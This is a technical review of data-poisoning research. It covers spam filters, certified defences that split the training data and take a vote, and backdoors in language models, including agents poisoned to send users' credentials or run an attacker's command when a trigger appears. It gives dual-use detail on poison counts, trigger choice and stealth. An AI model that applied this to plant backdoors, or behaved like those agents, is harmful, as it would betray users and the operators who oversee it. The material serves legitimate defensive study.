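For classifiers, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs usually grows in proportion to the seed, as it does for a full-memory centroid detector, but it often starts much lower. To get certain inputs misclassified, an attacker only has to outweigh the training examples relevant to those inputs, and even a large seed may contain few of them. If a spam filter's seed has no example of a word, a handful of poisoned emails can make the filter treat that word as a sign of spam, whether the seed holds a thousand emails or a million.

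### The limit on any learner

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that the earlier limit applies to nearly any such task. For an error rate of ε, the limit is a malicious share of ε/(1 + ε), or M = εN poisoned examples for N clean ones. More computing power does not raise this limit, and neither does a larger sample with the same share of poison.

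The proof uses two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose 5% of legitimate emails are invoices and 5% of spam emails are prize notices. For every 100 legitimate emails, the attacker adds five prize notices labelled as legitimate, and for every 100 spam emails, five invoices labelled as spam. Each label now has as many invoices as prize notices. The data would be the same if prize notices were legitimate, invoices were spam and the attacker had done the reverse. Whatever classifier the learner produces, it will misclassify 5% of the mail in one of the two situations.

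The attacker needs five poisoned emails per hundred because five honest emails per hundred determine how the classifier labels the disputed emails. Doubling the seed doubles the number of both. If the disputed emails made up only 0.1% of each class, the attacker would need one poisoned email per thousand.

This is a worst case, in which the data happen to suit the attacker. But the true limit can't be far below it for many simple families of rules. Kearns and Li also show that a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, given enough data, keeps its error below ε as long as the malicious share is below ε/4. For a seed of 100,000 and a target error of 5%, this learner can withstand about 1,260 poisoned examples, roughly a quarter of the limit. That number also grows in proportion to the seed.

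Learning also takes more data when the malicious share is close to the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that if the share is Δ below the limit, any learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + V/Δ examples, where V is the VC-dimension. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

Learners that train on only one class, such as anomaly detectors, can have a much lower limit. Kearns and Li give the example of a rule that requires several yes-or-no features to have particular values. If there are 101 possible features and the learner trains only on positive examples, the limit falls by a factor of 100. For a target error of 10% and a seed of 100,000, the limit is 100 poisoned examples instead of 10,000.

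### The spam filter at two sizes

Nelson ran the SpamBayes attack on training sets of two sizes, which gives some evidence on whether the percentage or the number of poisoned emails matters. One set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the other had 2,000, three-quarters of them spam. The messages came from a public collection based on Enron's email archive.

Each attack email had the headers of a real spam message and a body containing tens of thousands of words. Nelson assumed the user would correctly label these emails as spam. SpamBayes sorts mail into legitimate, spam and "unsure", and Nelson measured how much legitimate mail it classified as spam or unsure. Classifying legitimate mail as unsure counts as harm because the user has to search through the unsure messages by hand.

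With 101 attack emails added to the 10,000, the misclassification rate was 18% when the attacker used an English dictionary, 19% with the 25,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, and 37% with the 90,000 most common. A simulated attack containing every possible word reached 96%, though nobody could send such an email. In a separate test without an attack, the filter misclassified under 3% of legitimate mail. Nelson concluded that even the weakest attack would leave most users with no reason to keep the filter.

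The size of the training set made little difference when Nelson compared attacks with the same percentage of poison. For the smaller set, 1% is only about 20 emails. The number of poison emails the attacker needed therefore rose roughly in proportion to the seed, although the two sets differed in size by only a factor of five and also had different shares of spam.

Counting emails understates the attacker's contribution. When the emails made from the English dictionary were 2% of the messages, they contained seven times as many words as the entire original training set. A limit on message length would force the attacker to send more emails, but Nelson points out that the attacker could split the dictionary among them.

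### Why rare words have little protection

SpamBayes scores each word separately. It first compares how often the word appears in the two kinds of mail:

p = (share of spam containing the word)/(share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

It then pulls this value towards a neutral 0.5, most strongly for words it has seldom seen. If n training emails contain the word, its score with the default settings is

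q = (0.5 + np)/(1 + n).

A score near 0 indicates legitimate mail and a score near 1 indicates spam. The filter judges an email by combining the scores of at most 150 of its words, choosing the most extreme scores and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the seed contains 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam emails, a customer's surname that appears in ten of the legitimate emails and no spam has a score of 0.05. After 101 attack emails containing the surname, its score is 0.90. The same attack on a word that appears in 1,000 of the legitimate emails raises its score to only 0.09, so the word is still strong evidence that an email is legitimate.

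The attacker neutralises a word by making it as common in spam as in legitimate mail. This takes about ten emails for the surname. If the seed were ten times larger and the surname appeared in 100 legitimate emails, the attacker would need about 100 emails, so a larger seed helps with words it contains. But the score of a word missing from the seed depends only on the attack emails. It reaches 0.75 after one attack email and 0.95 after ten, however large the seed is. New customers, products and projects bring such words into a company's mail all the time.

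Very common words can't make up for this, because they appear in both kinds of mail and so have scores near 0.5. Much of the evidence that an email is legitimate probably comes from names and jargon, which are rarer.

An attacker who knows some of the words in a particular future email can exploit this with much shorter messages. Nelson's example is a company that wants a rival's bid to end up in the spam folder and can guess the names of the rival's products and staff. When the attacker knew half the words in the target email, 101 attack emails against a seed of 10,000 made the filter misclassify the target more than 90% of the time.

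### A bound on the damage after removing outliers

One natural defence is to remove unusual training examples before the classifier learns from them. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm an attacker could still do to a classifier defended in this way. Their method applies to classifiers that minimise a loss, a penalty for each example that grows as the classifier gets it more badly wrong. For any such classifier, the average loss on the clean data and the poison together is at most

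(average loss on the clean data) + (M/N) × (largest loss from any one example that passes the filter).

An algorithm searches for the classifier that makes this sum smallest, and the result bounds what any attack can achieve. The bound depends on the amount of poison only through the ratio M/N, so if the seed doubles, the bound stays the same with twice as many poisoned examples.

The bound depends on having enough data for the training loss to match the loss on new inputs, and on the filter not removing clean examples that the classifier needs.

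The filter removed examples that were too far from the average of their class. Steinhardt and colleagues tested it on two sets of images, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, and their bounds guaranteed that no attack could raise it above 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. On film reviews from IMDB, however, 3 poisoned reviews for every 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%.

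The difference came from the data. The average image of a 1 is far from the average image of a 7, so any image that passes the filter is close to its own class and can do little harm, whereas the average positive and negative reviews are close together. Reviews also have a very large number of features, many of them irrelevant to whether the review is positive, so the attacker has many ways to build a harmful review that looks ordinary.

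These results assumed a filter that knew the true class averages. When it had to estimate them from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift the averages first and then slip worse examples past the filter. With 30% poison, the error on the handwritten digits rose to 40%. (An operator could calculate the averages from a small trusted set instead.)

Later attacks weakened confidence in filtering as a general defence. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) cite Koh and colleagues (2022) among the evidence that such defences fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. These failures led them and others to seek guarantees that don't depend on recognising poison.

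### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence that divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding one example cannot move any other. One poisoned example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

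Suppose 1,200 models vote on an image of a handwritten digit, with 800 votes for "3", 300 for "8" and the rest spread across other digits. Each poisoned image can turn at most one vote for "3" into a vote for "8", which narrows the lead of 500 by two, so fewer than 250 poisoned images can't change the result. This number, called a certificate, is a lower bound on M for that image. It can't exceed k/2, even if all the models agree.

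The table gives the certificate that at least half the test images reach while being classified correctly. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB of German traffic signs.

| Training set | Models | Examples per model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
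| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the same data into more parts raises the ceiling of k/2 but leaves each model with less to learn from. Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that a model trained on 20 examples still gives a useful vote. With photographs, going from 50 models to 250 lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points and also lowers the certificate.

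More data removes this conflict. If each model needs n examples, a training set of N supports N/n models. Let g be the winner's lead as a share of all the votes. The certificate is then about

gN/(2n),

which is proportional to N. If CIFAR-10 had 500,000 images, for instance, the operator could train 500 models on 1,000 images each. The vote shares should stay about the same, so the certificate should rise from 9 to about 90.

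The guarantee holds as long as the attacker has added no more than the certified number of examples, even if none of the data is clean. An operator who has a clean seed could also train some of the models only on that seed. The attacker can't change those models' votes, so if they are a majority and all agree, no amount of poison can change the result. But new honest data can't change it either, as with a pinned window.

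### A better learner in place of a larger seed

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that when the training set has N/n poisoned examples, a random sample of n will contain one poisoned example on average.

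They prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks. In one, there are m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise each input's label. The learner needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing a given input, and the attacker needs to change only the roughly N/m examples that contain it. This is the same situation as the rare words in the spam filter.

If the conjecture is right, halving the number of examples a learner needs should help the defender as much as doubling the data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on automatically altered copies of their images as well as the originals, a standard technique called data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, each model reached the same accuracy with half the data, so they could train twice as many models, and the certificates roughly doubled. On the traffic signs, the certificates more than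 tripled. Accuracy stayed about the same in both cases.

### Newer certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees from the same data by using each example to train several models, in a pattern that still limits the example's influence. Bagging, an older, related method, trains each model on a random sample of the data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that bagging's guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

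Certificates are much larger when the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn general features from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half the test images against 392 changed labels, at 89% accuracy. The same number of models gave no useful certificate against attackers who could add images.

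These guarantees assume that a single poisoned example can reverse any model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest changed labels that would reverse enough votes to change the overall prediction. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten models certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models certified the old way. With ten models, the old method can never certify more than five changed labels. The exact calculation covers only changed labels, and it applies to extremely wide neural networks, whose training follows a simpler mathematical form.

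When data are scarce, the loss of accuracy can be severe. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify the items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On one standard data set, dividing the labels among 100 models reduced accuracy to just over 20%. A new training method raised it to between 70% and 80% and also improved the certificates. But when the attacker could change both labels and links, there was only enough data for about ten models, and they had almost no guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

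Voting also works for text. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide a language model's fine-tuning data among several copies, which vote on each word or word fragment. One changed vote early in an answer can alter everything after it, so it is hard to certify that the whole answer stays the same. They therefore also certify that an attacker can't produce a specific harmful output. For models that operate software tools, some of these guarantees held with up to 0.5% of the data modified. In tests with hidden triggers, voting reduced attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that the operator has to run every copy to produce each answer.

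### Attacks on a single input

An attacker who cares about only one input can concentrate all the poison on it. In the theory of targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the training set and the input that the learner will have to classify, then changes M = ηN of the N training examples, where η is the fraction changed.

The damage depends on whether some rule available to the learner classifies everything correctly. If one does, the best achievable error is about Vη, a result that Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, credit to Hanneke and colleagues. Chornomaz and colleagues solved the harder case, known as agnostic learning, in which even the best rule makes some mistakes. There the attacker can force an error of about

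√(Vη)

above that of the best rule, and a suitable learner can hold it to that level, up to logarithmic factors.

To cause an extra error of e, the attacker therefore needs about eN/V poisoned examples if a perfect rule exists and e²N/V if none does. For a training set of 100,000, a VC-dimension of 100 and an extra error of 10%, that is about 100 and 10 poisoned examples respectively, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Kearns and Li's limit for an attacker with no particular target is 10,000.

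V appears in the formula because a flexible family of rules can label up to V inputs independently. If the data are spread evenly over those inputs, only one example in V gives any information about the target, and the attacker can ignore the rest.

The square root comes from inputs whose correct label is nearly a toss-up. If a learner sees N tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next will match whichever side came up more often, the attacker only has to reverse a narrow majority. With 10,000 tosses, changing 100 is nearly always enough. With a million, it takes about 1,000. The number of changes needed grows with the square root of N, so with a seed 100 times larger, the attacker has to change only ten times as many tosses.

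Every learner that predicts without randomness has this weakness in the agnostic case. Even when η is only around 1/√N, an attacker can push the learner's error on such inputs close to 100%. Wang and colleagues cite a related proof that changing roughly √N examples is enough to achieve the attacker's goal whenever that outcome already had a reasonable chance of happening without an attack.

If the learner is randomised, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs again grows in proportion to the seed. The learner that Chornomaz and colleagues analyse picks a rule at random, strongly favouring rules that make fewer mistakes on the training data. As the share of heads rises past one half, the chance that it predicts heads increases gradually instead of jumping from zero to one, so a small change to the data has only a small effect. A randomised learner can have the same guarantee even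 when the attacker knows its random choices in advance. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, the seed must be four times as large to halve the extra error.

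## Does more clean data make a language model harder to backdoor?

More clean data mostly doesn't make a language model harder to backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Moving the centre of a full-memory detector takes a number of poisoned points proportional to the size of the seed, but planting a simple backdoor in a language model takes roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the model trains on a little clean text or 20 times as much. The main evidence comes from Souly and colleagues, and several studies from 2026 support or complicate their finding.

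### 72 models and 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch at four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). At each size, they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

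The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Its effect was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is high for text that is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents the rise passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

At the standard ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the number of poisoned documents needed for the attack had grown in proportion, it would have risen from between 100 and 250 for the smallest model to between about 2,200 and 5,400 for the largest. Models of each size also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

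However, the models grew along with their data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so extra clean text might have weakened the poison while the extra parameters made up for it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that larger models are easier to poison when trained on the same amount of text. The runs with half and twice the usual text isolate the effect of clean data by varying it fourfold without changing the model. The poison worked about equally well in all of them, so the amount of poison needed does not rise in proportion to the clean data, though a slight rise could go unnoticed over so small a range.

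### Poisoning a model that starts clean

None of these 72 models had clean initial data, since poisoned text could appear at any point in training. Souly and colleagues came closer to testing that defence with Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published saved copies from throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model at three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches, and trained each copy on up to ten batches of only poisoned text. That text contained a trigger meant to make the model switch from English to German.

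All three copies learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Under the linear law for averages, the last copy would have needed about 16 poisoned batches.

All three copies used the same learning rate. When each copy instead used the rate from its own stage of the original training, the number of batches was still about the same, but the earliest copy gave noisier results.

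Four batches contain about 4,100 passages, many more than 250 documents, perhaps partly because such concentrated poison is inefficient. In further runs from the halfway copy, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had seen, and very little on how much clean text came between them. But when each poisoned batch had a higher proportion of poison, the model had to see more poisoned passages in total. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison, so packing many poisoned passages into one step wastes some of them.

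### Fine-tuning with 100 times more clean data

The amount of clean data is easier to vary in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, to comply with them when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

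They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to answer in German after a trigger. The backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a related backdoor, with datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

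To describe the small remaining effect of clean data, Souly and colleagues had a program search for a simple formula that fitted their results. For Llama it found

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^M),

where n is the size of the dataset and M the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate constant, 0.86^M must shrink as fast as the logarithm of n grows. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises that logarithm by two-thirds, which an attacker can offset with three or four more poisoned examples. The formula for the Pythia experiments did not contain n at all. Other formulas could fit the same results, so the exact form means little, but all the measurements agree that the effect is small.

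For every poisoned example, the dataset in the Llama experiment also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data do not dilute the poison, but not what a large number of extra refusals would have done.

### Clean data before, around and after the poison

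In one test, clean data that came before the poison made the attack harder. Souly and colleagues placed all the poison at the end of fine-tuning, after the harmless instructions. The attack succeeded with about 100 poisoned examples but not with 20. When they shortened the clean fine-tuning so that the whole dataset had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, the attack succeeded with fewer poisoned examples. They have no good explanation, but suggest that clean fine-tuning may move the model's weights to a region where the backdoor behaviour is harder to learn.

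The results for poison at the beginning are less clear. According to the text, 20 examples were enough, but according to the caption of a graph of the same tests, poison there was mostly ineffective. Mixing the poison evenly through the dataset worked best.

The learning rate made more difference than the amount of clean data. When the rate fell steadily to almost zero during fine-tuning, poison at the end had little effect. In the GPT-3.5 tests, reducing the rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A detector with fading weights is also harder to move when its update rate is low, but the same reduction would multiply the amount of poison needed by sixteen. An operator could train on trusted data at a high rate and on everything else at a low one, but the model would then also learn less from clean new data.

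Training on clean data after the poison weakened the backdoor. In the Llama tests, 100,000 further clean examples brought its success rate close to zero, however much poison the model had been trained on. The rate fell more slowly in the Pythia tests. After five poisoned batches near the end of training, the model finished its original schedule on clean text, and the backdoor still worked some of the time. Its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so each further reduction took much more text than the one before.

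This clean training also made the backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes switched to German when given a string that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing this but still responded to the real trigger.

### The 161-run grid

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour. They used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as an agent that issues commands to a computer. Once the date reaches a chosen year, the backdoor makes the model add a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted an attack as successful if the model added the command in at least 90% of conversations containing the trigger.

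No backdoor attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half the training set was poisoned. Attempts commonly succeeded once there were about 1,000. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by the poisoned share of the training set instead, they found no steady trend in success.

Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds ended with almost identical training losses, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An operator who tests one run and finds no backdoor therefore can't assume that the same data will be harmless in the next run.

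The amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, but the data resembled the poison much more closely than the harmless instructions in the Llama experiment did. Each poisoned example was a copy of a clean conversation, with the date changed and one command added. Even with clean data this similar, adding more of it did not raise the number of poisoned examples needed.

### When clean examples strengthen the poison

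Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up a trait from data written by another copy of itself, even when the data seem unrelated to the trait. After fine-tuning on these lists alone, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. After fine-tuning on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

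The extra training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, and 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones produced at most 4%.

The effect also appeared without the number lists. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained the model on 600 examples that gave outdated names for birds, again for Michael, and checked whether its other answers to him began to sound like the 19th century. About 8% did when the model trained on only the poisoned examples. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users modern names raised this to 72%. A small classifier of handwritten digits misread digits the attacker had never poisoned when the image had a white patch in the corner. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits the attacker had poisoned raised the error rate on patched images from 10% to 60%, while 9,000 more clean images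 of the other digits lowered it slightly.

The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name), so poisoned examples alone don't establish which of them is linked to German. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task.

A small regression model makes this precise. Let t be how strongly the model associates the trait with the task, and r how strongly it associates it with the trigger. The M poisoned examples push t + r towards 1, and B clean examples of the same task push t towards 0. A penalty for departing from the original model acts like imaginary clean data, with a examples that contain only the task and c that contain only the trigger. Training then minimises

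M(t + r − 1)² + (a + B)t² + cr²,

and the solution for the trigger is

r = 1/(1 + c/M + c/(a + B)).

Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the prompt. The table is calculated from their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

| Clean examples of the same task, B | r with 5,000 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed for r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
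| 0 | 0.03 | impossible |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | impossible |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 1,763 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 1,523 |
| No limit | 0.77 | 1,500 |

As the clean data grow, the attacker needs fewer poisoned examples, whereas against a centroid detector the attacker needs more. The number never falls below c, and the experiments also showed a minimum. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it learned to answer Michael in German.

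Unrelated clean data do not have this effect. When general instructions replaced the clean lists of numbers, the model gave no German answers. The backdoor also weakened when the poison was so diluted that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. The regression model doesn't account for this weakening, which doesn't occur with all backdoors, since most of the batches in the 72-model experiment would have contained no poison.

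These experiments used small models and were almost entirely about fine-tuning. Other kinds of poison don't need clean data to work. With Gemma-3-4b-it, 50,000 or more poisoned lists were enough on their own.

### The effective seed

The simplest explanation for why the attacker needs a constant amount of poisoned data is that clean data restrain a behaviour only if they are relevant to it. Hardly any clean text contains the attacker's trigger, so even a large clean dataset has almost no examples of how the model should respond to it. The spam filter had the same weakness with words missing from its clean initial data.

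In the regression model, the effective seed is c. Adding examples of the task without the trigger increases B but doesn't change c. If K clean examples contained the trigger without the task or the trait, such as ordinary conversations with Michael in English, they would have the same effect as the imaginary examples in c. The minimum number of poisoned examples for r = 0.5 would then rise from c to c + K. With K = 10,000, it would be 11,500 instead of 1,500. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore proportional to the clean data again, if only the relevant clean data are counted.

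Forgetting early training, as a detector with fading weights does, would explain why the three Pythia copies were equally easy to poison, but not why poison works when clean text keeps arriving. If clean text counteracted a backdoor the way honest points counteract an attempt to shift a detector's centre, the attacker's 0.00016% share of the data in the largest models would have had almost no effect. The backdoor formed anyway, so the clean text around the poison can hardly have counteracted it.

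Clean training after poisoning does weaken backdoors, but data that bear on the backdoored behaviour weaken them much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they trained the model against answering in German, and 100 of them cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the rate almost to zero, whereas more than a million passages of ordinary text had only weakened the backdoor. The training settings differed, so the comparison is rough.

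The number of clean examples containing the trigger word is too simple a measure of protection. Tan and colleagues tried the common word "make" as a trigger as well as rare words, and the choice made little difference, even though ordinary text is full of "make" and should have provided a large effective seed. The poison put the word at the end of a harmful request, where it almost never occurs in clean text. This suggests that the clean data that matter are those that resemble the whole triggered input, so an operator who searched the seed for a suspicious word could badly overestimate the protection.

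None of these studies varied the number of clean examples that contain the trigger in the same kind of input, which would be the most direct test. An operator could not easily use such examples as a defence, because the attacker chooses the trigger.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a mathematical model in which the effective seed can be calculated. Each training example is about only one of P features. If clean examples far outnumber the features, every feature has plenty of clean data and a few poisoned examples average out. If there are about as many examples as features, a typical feature has only one or two clean examples, and a single poisoned one can outweigh them. The attacker then seriously damages every feature the poison reaches, which is a fraction of about M/P.

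### General damage and triggered behaviour

If clean data help only on inputs they are relevant to, they should protect a model's ordinary behaviour much better than its behaviour after a trigger. General damage would then depend on the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, while triggered behaviour would depend on the number of poisoned examples.

In 161 runs on Qwen3-4B, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned to add the malicious command, and the balance between poisoned and clean examples determined whether it also did so without the trigger. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 produced models that added the command in no more than 2% of ordinary conversations. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only seven of 27 successful runs did. Extra clean data are therefore useful to an attacker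 who wants to stay hidden.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of models that pick up broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training data, describes fine-tuning a model on a mixture of poisonous recipes for fish and harmless recipes for other dishes. With 20% poisonous recipes, the model seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. These answers became more common as the share of poisonous recipes rose from 10% to 30%. This doesn't contradict the other results, because comparing shares alone can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number of poisonous recipes.

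*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a partial exception. Raising the amount of benign data from the lowest setting to the highest only reduced the rate of harmful answers to prompts with a trigger from 22.8% to 18.5%, as the explanation predicts. But even with no benign data, the model gave almost no harmful answers to prompts without the trigger, so it had tied the behaviour to the trigger without clean examples for contrast.

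For general damage on its own, Halder and colleagues trained language models with different shares of poisoned text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The increase was roughly proportional to a power of the share,

damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a,

where C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training. If the damage changed smoothly with the share around the best clean model, a would normally be 2. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and the theory attributes this to rare, extreme examples that carry much of the useful information.

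In one version of their mathematical model, the exponent a is 1 when clean data are plentiful for every feature, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original value also cuts the damage to a hundredth. When clean data are scarce, a is 0.5, and the same cut reduces the damage only to a tenth. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that clean data limit general damage, but less well where they are scarce. The experiments on language models don't test the effect of the poisoned share separately from that of the number of poisoned examples, because the two rise together when the total amount of text is fixed.

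Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved the equations for a single artificial neuron. Poisoning a small share π of one class changes the neuron's accuracy on clean inputs only in proportion to π², so ordinary tests barely detect the attack. The backdoor's success depends on πα² in a linear classifier, where α is the strength of the trigger, and on πα⁴ in a neuron that can adapt to the trigger. Doubling the trigger's strength therefore lets the attacker cut the poisoned share to a sixteenth if the neuron can adapt, compared with a quarter for the linear classifier.

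This helps explain why so little poison can be enough, but not why M would stay constant. A trigger of fixed strength requires a fixed share of poisoned data, so M still grows in proportion to the clean data. To keep M constant while the clean data grew a hundredfold, the attacker would have to make the trigger about three times as strong.

Some evidence also links triggered behaviour to the share of data that is poisoned. Clarke and colleagues cite an attack on human feedback, the ratings used to train a model to be polite and safe, that failed to produce a general-purpose backdoor when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. They also cite a case in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean data almost eliminated a trait that had no trigger, as expected if untriggered traits depend on the poisoned share.

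### Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers train a language model in several stages, so an attacker who poisons the first needs the backdoor to survive the rest. Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, by fine-tuning it on example conversations, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and applying reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent run a command of the attacker's choice. The attack counted as successful in a test if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

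With the more effective trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, the attack succeeded on the 4-billion-parameter model 92.0% of the time after the first of these stages and 92.7% after the last. The final rates for the two smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. A rare string of characters was a much less effective trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% on the largest model. The poison did not reduce the models' general ability, and the agents never ran the command on a standard set of tasks that did not contain the trigger.

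Other backdoors have not survived later clean training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one that worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 2% poisoned. Clean training on pairs of better and worse answers then deactivated it in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Whether a backdoor survives may depend on whether the later training bears on the behaviour, as with the German questions, but the experiments also differ in when the poisoned data was introduced and what behaviour the model learned from it.

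A backdoor can need far more poisoned documents to survive than to be planted. Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string test on their largest model with fewer poisoned documents. The final success rate was 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents in the comparison run, 0.8% with 50,000, and 1.4% with 2,500. They ran each of the two smaller amounts only once, and they attribute the higher rate at 2,500 than at 50,000 to chance. The backdoor barely worked with 2,500 documents, although that is ten times the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

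### How much the number varies

| Study | Behaviour | Clean data | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 6–260 billion tokens | 100–250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Answers in German | 1,000–100,000 examples | 50–90 |
| Tan and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | 1,000–10,000 examples | About 50 |
| Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German to one name | 100,000 examples | About 500 |
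| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden command | 795–3,181 examples | 750–1,000 |

The studies define success differently, so the last column gives only a rough comparison. Even so, 250 is clearly not a universal constant, because the number changes with the behaviour, the learning rate and how the poison is spread through training.

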